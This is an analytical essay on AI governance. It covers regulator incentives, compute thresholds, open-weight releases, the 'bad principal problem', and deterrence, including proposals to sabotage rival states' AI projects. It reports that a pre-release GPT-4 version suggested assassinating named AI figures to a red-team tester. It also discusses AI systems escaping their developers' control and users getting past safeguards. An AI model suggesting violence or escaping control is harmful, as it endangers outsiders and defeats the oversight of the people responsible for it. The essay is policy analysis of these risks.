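The last row matters most because companies in the model can see how thorough their regulator is before they decide how to behave. If a regulator becomes thorough, the companies behave safely and it has nobody to catch. It then loses its investment and becomes lazy again, and the companies return to taking risks. A bigger bounty doesn't help, since the regulator never collects it. Under the vigilant incentive, the same regulator earns 0.2 by being thorough and nothing by being lazy.

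That incentive has weaknesses too. If companies always behave well, lazy regulators earn more than thorough ones, so standards can slip until somebody notices. If companies always behave badly, a thorough regulator loses 0.57, because it is paid only when it catches both of the competing companies it oversees (a 36% chance). The government also has to find some violations that the regulators missed, so it still needs its own inspectors.

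A reward for informants is a kind of bounty, but it doesn't fail for the same reason as other bounties, because an employee learns about the danger through an ordinary job and doesn't have to invest in finding it. If the prospect of a reward makes the employer behave, the employee loses nothing. A private firm that searched for hidden data centres would have the same problem as the regulator, although a developer would find it harder to adjust its behaviour if it couldn't tell how hard the firm was looking.

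The model also assumes that a government can force every company to hire a regulator before releasing its AI, but an unknown developer wouldn't hire one.

### Developers without a gatekeeper

Gatekeepers lose control as training takes less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language ability halves roughly every eight months. If that continued, training that now takes 760 H100s would take 95 in two years and about 12 in four. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would then have to check many more harmless customers. The leading models would still need huge amounts of computing power, so gatekeepers would keep more control over the most capable systems than over systems that only match earlier models.

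A state that owns its suppliers can order them to cooperate, and fining them would only move money between parts of the government. Other countries can restrict supplies from further up the supply chain. The proposed Match Act, which is in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, would restrict the machines that companies such as the Dutch firm ASML sell to Chinese chipmakers. But ASML has a strong reason to resist, because it expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The restrictions also would not affect Chinese chipmakers' possession of machines ASML has already delivered.

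AI safety laws often exempt small developers on purpose. Illinois's SB 315 binds only large developers, and most of the duties in California's SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500m in annual revenue. These limits spare start-ups a lot of paperwork, but they also exempt a secret project with no revenue, however powerful its AI is.

Open-weight models are the hardest case, because once people have downloaded one, they need almost nothing more from a supplier. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the open release of the most powerful models and blocking malicious developers from large computing clusters. The company that trained the model is the last one that can effectively control who gets it, and it can do so only until it publishes the weights.

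## Do incentives work on developers who intend harm?

An AI that obeys a malicious developer can do more harm to other people than one that doesn't. For example, a gang can't rob many people if its AI agent keeps emptying the gang's own accounts.

### When obedience is the danger

The "bad principal problem" takes its name from economics, where a principal is someone who delegates work to someone else. Guest and colleagues explain that alignment helps a malicious principal by making the AI more useful and less likely to cause an accident that hurts its owner.

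Making an AI more obedient helps a malicious person only if that person is the one the AI obeys. When OpenAI makes ChatGPT follow OpenAI's wishes more closely, a fraudster who uses ChatGPT gets less help, because OpenAI doesn't want to help fraudsters. But if a totalitarian government runs its own AI for mass surveillance, making that AI more obedient leads to more surveillance.

Alignment is a dual-use technology, meaning it can serve harmful purposes as well as good ones. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in two rounds, first to be as helpful as possible to users and then to refuse harmful requests. A tester using the version from after the first round pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI down. The model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, and gave names and reasons. OpenAI never planned to release that version, but a malicious developer could use the same methods and stop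 after the first round.

Outsiders may be better off if a malicious developer's AI obeys its owner, because an AI that escapes may harm everyone. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of escaping and doing $1,000bn of damage to outsiders. If it obeys, the developer uses it to do $100bn of damage. The expected damage is $280bn (0.2 × $1,000bn + 0.8 × $100bn). Better alignment that cut the chance of escape to 5% would reduce it to $145bn.

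But this assumes that the developer would use the AI either way. Guest and colleagues point out that even malicious people are less willing to use a system prone to catastrophic accidents. If the developer had a 30% chance of using the riskier AI and a 90% chance of using the safer one, better alignment would raise the expected damage from $84bn to about $131bn. It would also increase the damage if an obedient AI could do more harm than an escaped one, as it might in the hands of a government that wanted to stay in power forever.

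Neither controllable nor uncontrollable AI is acceptable in the hands of developers who intend harm, so Guest and colleagues want to limit the open release of powerful models. The public could still use these models through a website instead of downloading them. Some users would get around the safeguards, but the company could then change the model or close their accounts.

### Punishing the attempt or making it fail

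If malicious people can get a powerful AI anyway, other people can try to deter them from using it. Deterrence by punishment threatens them with a loss if they attack. Deterrence by denial convinces them that the attack will fail or won't be worth the trouble. In a simple model, they attack if

s × B > C + p × F

where s is the chance of success, B is what success is worth to them, C is the cost of trying, p is the chance of punishment and F is how much the punishment would hurt them.

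Punishment deters attackers through the expected penalty, p × F. It works only if they know about the threat, believe it, value what it endangers, and expect someone to trace the attack to them. Denial lowers the attack's chance of success (s) or its benefit to the attackers (B), and it works even when nobody knows who they are.

Suppose a theft would be worth $100m to a gang, costs $5m to prepare and has a 50% chance of success. The gang considers prison as bad as losing $500m, but sees only a 2% chance of it. The gang attacks, because it expects to gain $50m and lose $15m. Police could deter it by raising the chance of prison above 9%. The victims could also deter it by improving their defences until the theft had less than a 15% chance of success. If the gang didn't mind prison, the defences would have to reduce the chance of success below 5%.

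| Attacker | What punishment can threaten | What weakens that threat | Examples of denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Money and liberty | Anonymity, or a government that protects them | Repaired software, checks on large payments |
| Hostile states | Trade, territory, the leaders' power | Doubt about who attacked, fear of starting a war | Well-defended power grids, sabotage of the AI project |
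| Small violent groups | Members' lives, their cause, the country that shelters them | Willingness to die, no fixed property | Restricted access to pathogens, vaccines |

Punishment works on some criminals. WormGPT's maker gave up the business after a journalist identified him, apparently without any charge against him. The Russian officers whom American prosecutors charged over NotPetya had less to fear, because their government supported them.

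Small groups may have nothing to bomb or confiscate, so governments sometimes threaten whoever shelters them. The United States overthrew the Taliban in 2001 after they refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders. Such a threat can prevent an attack only if the host believes it beforehand and can restrain the group. If a group rents computers under a false name, its host may not know it is there.

An advantage of denial is that AI can help with it. Guest and colleagues suggest using AI to find and repair security flaws before other people's AIs exploit them. But attackers blocked at one company may move to another, so denial has to cover most of the likely victims.

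Deterrence can also make a hostile developer want to control its AI. A state that expects retaliation for an attack has a reason to prevent its AI from launching one without orders. But deterrence does not give the state a reason to make the AI harmless, and the state may still attack when it thinks it can avoid blame.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter each other from pursuing dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that kept nuclear powers from attacking each other.

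The argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. A country that had it alone might be able to dominate all the others. If that country lost control of it, the others would be in danger too. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whether or not the developer can control its AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* expects states to start with mild measures against rival AI projects and escalate if those fail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks and the corruption of models as possible forms of sabotage, along with the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains in extreme cases. It adds that an arrangement based on the threat of sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had enough ability to sabotage it.

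Unlike nuclear retaliation, this sabotage would come before the harm. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that it can deter even if the victim never learns who sabotaged the project. But somebody still has to find the project, so a developer that no foreign spy has noticed has little reason to fear sabotage.

The proposal could encourage states to develop AI in ways that their rivals can see are under control. Suppose a government can either automate its AI research fully and in secret, or work more slowly, with people approving each step and foreign inspectors watching. If nobody interfered, the secret project would be worth 100 to the government and the open one 60. If rivals have a 60% chance of wrecking the secret project and a 10% chance of wrecking the open one, the secret project is worth 40 on average and the open one 54. With the other numbers unchanged,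 the government prefers the open project as long as the secret one has more than a 46% chance of being wrecked.

Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point without numbers. They would tie the threat to especially risky methods, so that even a state determined to continue would turn to less risky ones.

If inspectors confirm that a superintelligence obeys its government perfectly, rival countries can worry less about an accident but may worry more about conquest. To be safe from sabotage, a state would also have to show that it wasn't far ahead, or give its rivals reason to believe it wouldn't use its lead against them.

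### What would rivals have to see?

Spies can count chips and data centres, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that these are unreliable signs of progress. Better algorithms or more efficient use of data can matter as much and are harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less computing power than competing American models. A country might also alarm a rival needlessly by stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service.

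False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 1 in 100 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and spies recognise 90% of the real ones but also wrongly accuse 5% of the others. Of 10,000 projects, they would correctly accuse 90 and wrongly accuse 495, so about 85% of their accusations would be false. A government that attacked after every accusation would mostly attack harmless projects.

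The states also need some idea of where the threshold lies. Hendrycks has suggested an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs develop the next generation of AI with no human involvement. *Refining MAIM*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay that represents only its author's views, objects that this threshold comes dangerously late. AIs take over research gradually, so a state could approach the threshold without taking any single step that seemed to justify an attack. Training a model to write better software will probably also make it better at AI research, even if nobody intends that.

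The essay also argues that the proposal is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. It suggests instead a threshold that outsiders can see earlier, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Such a threshold would be easier to enforce but would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

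Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has seemed willing to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. The cyberattack comparison seems imperfect to me because everybody would notice if the American power grid failed, but rivals might disagree about whether a recursion had begun.

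### Would the threat stop anyone?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their argument that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having a rival wreck it. If sabotage is all the state has to fear, it therefore has reason to continue, because it might succeed.

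Sabotage might not wreck the project. The MIRI essay notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games its author had seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that deterrence would slow AI rather than halt it permanently, though it still describes deterrence as promising. It warns that if states protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left, and that this would be dangerously unstable.

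A state could strengthen the threat by promising to attack other targets as well, but that would be deterrence by punishment and could start a war. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also fears that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could lead to an attack.

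Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They also say that deterrence can be useful without stopping a project, because a state that has to protect its data centres has less money for research. This is a reasonable defence of a more modest claim, that deterrence can slow a hostile project and give everyone else time to prepare, though the project may still succeed.

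Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates how likely the whole sequence is, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

| Step | Delaney's estimate, if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
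| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25%, which is the chance both that the threat and use of sabotage slow AI by six months or more and that the United States then gives way. Delaney presents it as the chance of the delay alone, but the second step already includes that delay, so on these figures its chance is 42%. All three numbers are one analyst's judgement.

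Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centres to stay visible and vulnerable. Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite policy, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would hide, disperse and protect its computers so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise favour making the American AI industry more resilient, without trying to restrict the pace of progress.

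Much of the disagreement is about how quickly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and to affect some fields years before others, so no country could suddenly dominate the rest. On this view, states are unlikely to face the problem that sabotage is meant to solve. But if he is wrong, hidden and well-protected data centres would make it harder to stop a state that was about to lose control of its AI.

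Neither policy does much about a small group with a downloaded model, because such a group has no large data centre for a foreign government to watch or attack.

### People whom no penalty moves

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials such as glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never use one, but he thinks the few who did could destroy many cities.

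The self-interest argument applies only weakly to these developers. They need their AI to obey long enough to do what they want, but by their own standards they lose nothing if it then escapes and kills everyone.

Few people seem to have both wanted destruction on this scale and had the means to attempt it. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is probably the closest case. It had trained scientists and a lot of money, and its leader prophesied the end of the world. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but it used a strain meant for animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have died. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands. Even so, its leader went into hiding afterwards, so he still cared what happened to him.

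Thousands of people have carried out suicide attacks since the 1980s. Most belonged to movements they hoped would outlive them, so they weren't trying to destroy everything. A threat to the movement might have deterred some of them, even though a threat to their own lives wouldn't have.

In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board, including himself. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out. The door worked as designed, but the person controlling it intended harm, which makes this a simple case of the bad principal problem. No penalty could have deterred him, but a second person in the cockpit might have stopped him.

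These cases suggest that the desire for mass destruction, indifference to death and technical skill rarely occur together. The historical record may be incomplete, since governments keep some foiled plots secret and other plotters presumably give up without telling anyone. It also covers a time when few people could have killed millions.

The rarity of attackers offers less protection as more people become able to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one in a million of these people would attempt it in any given year, each deciding independently. The chance of at least one attempt then rises with the number of capable people, just as the chance of a mistake rises with the number of developers. The last column assumes that the police stop nine out of ten would-be attackers before they begin.

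| People with the means | Chance of an attempt each year | If police stop 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 10% |
| 10 million | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Each time the number of capable people grows tenfold, it cancels out the benefit of stopping nine attackers in ten.

The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and many attempts would fail, as most of Aum's did. But Aum failed with anthrax partly because it lacked expertise, and an obedient AI might supply some of it. Defenders will have AI too, and they can use better models first if open-weight models stay several months behind the best closed ones. That lead may be long enough to fix a lot of software, but it is probably too short to develop a vaccine and give it to everyone.

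Bostrom considers whether governments could prevent such attacks by watching everybody all the time, using AI to help analyse the recordings. He recognises that this power could be abused. A government with this power and an AI that never refused an order could become a bad principal that nobody could remove.
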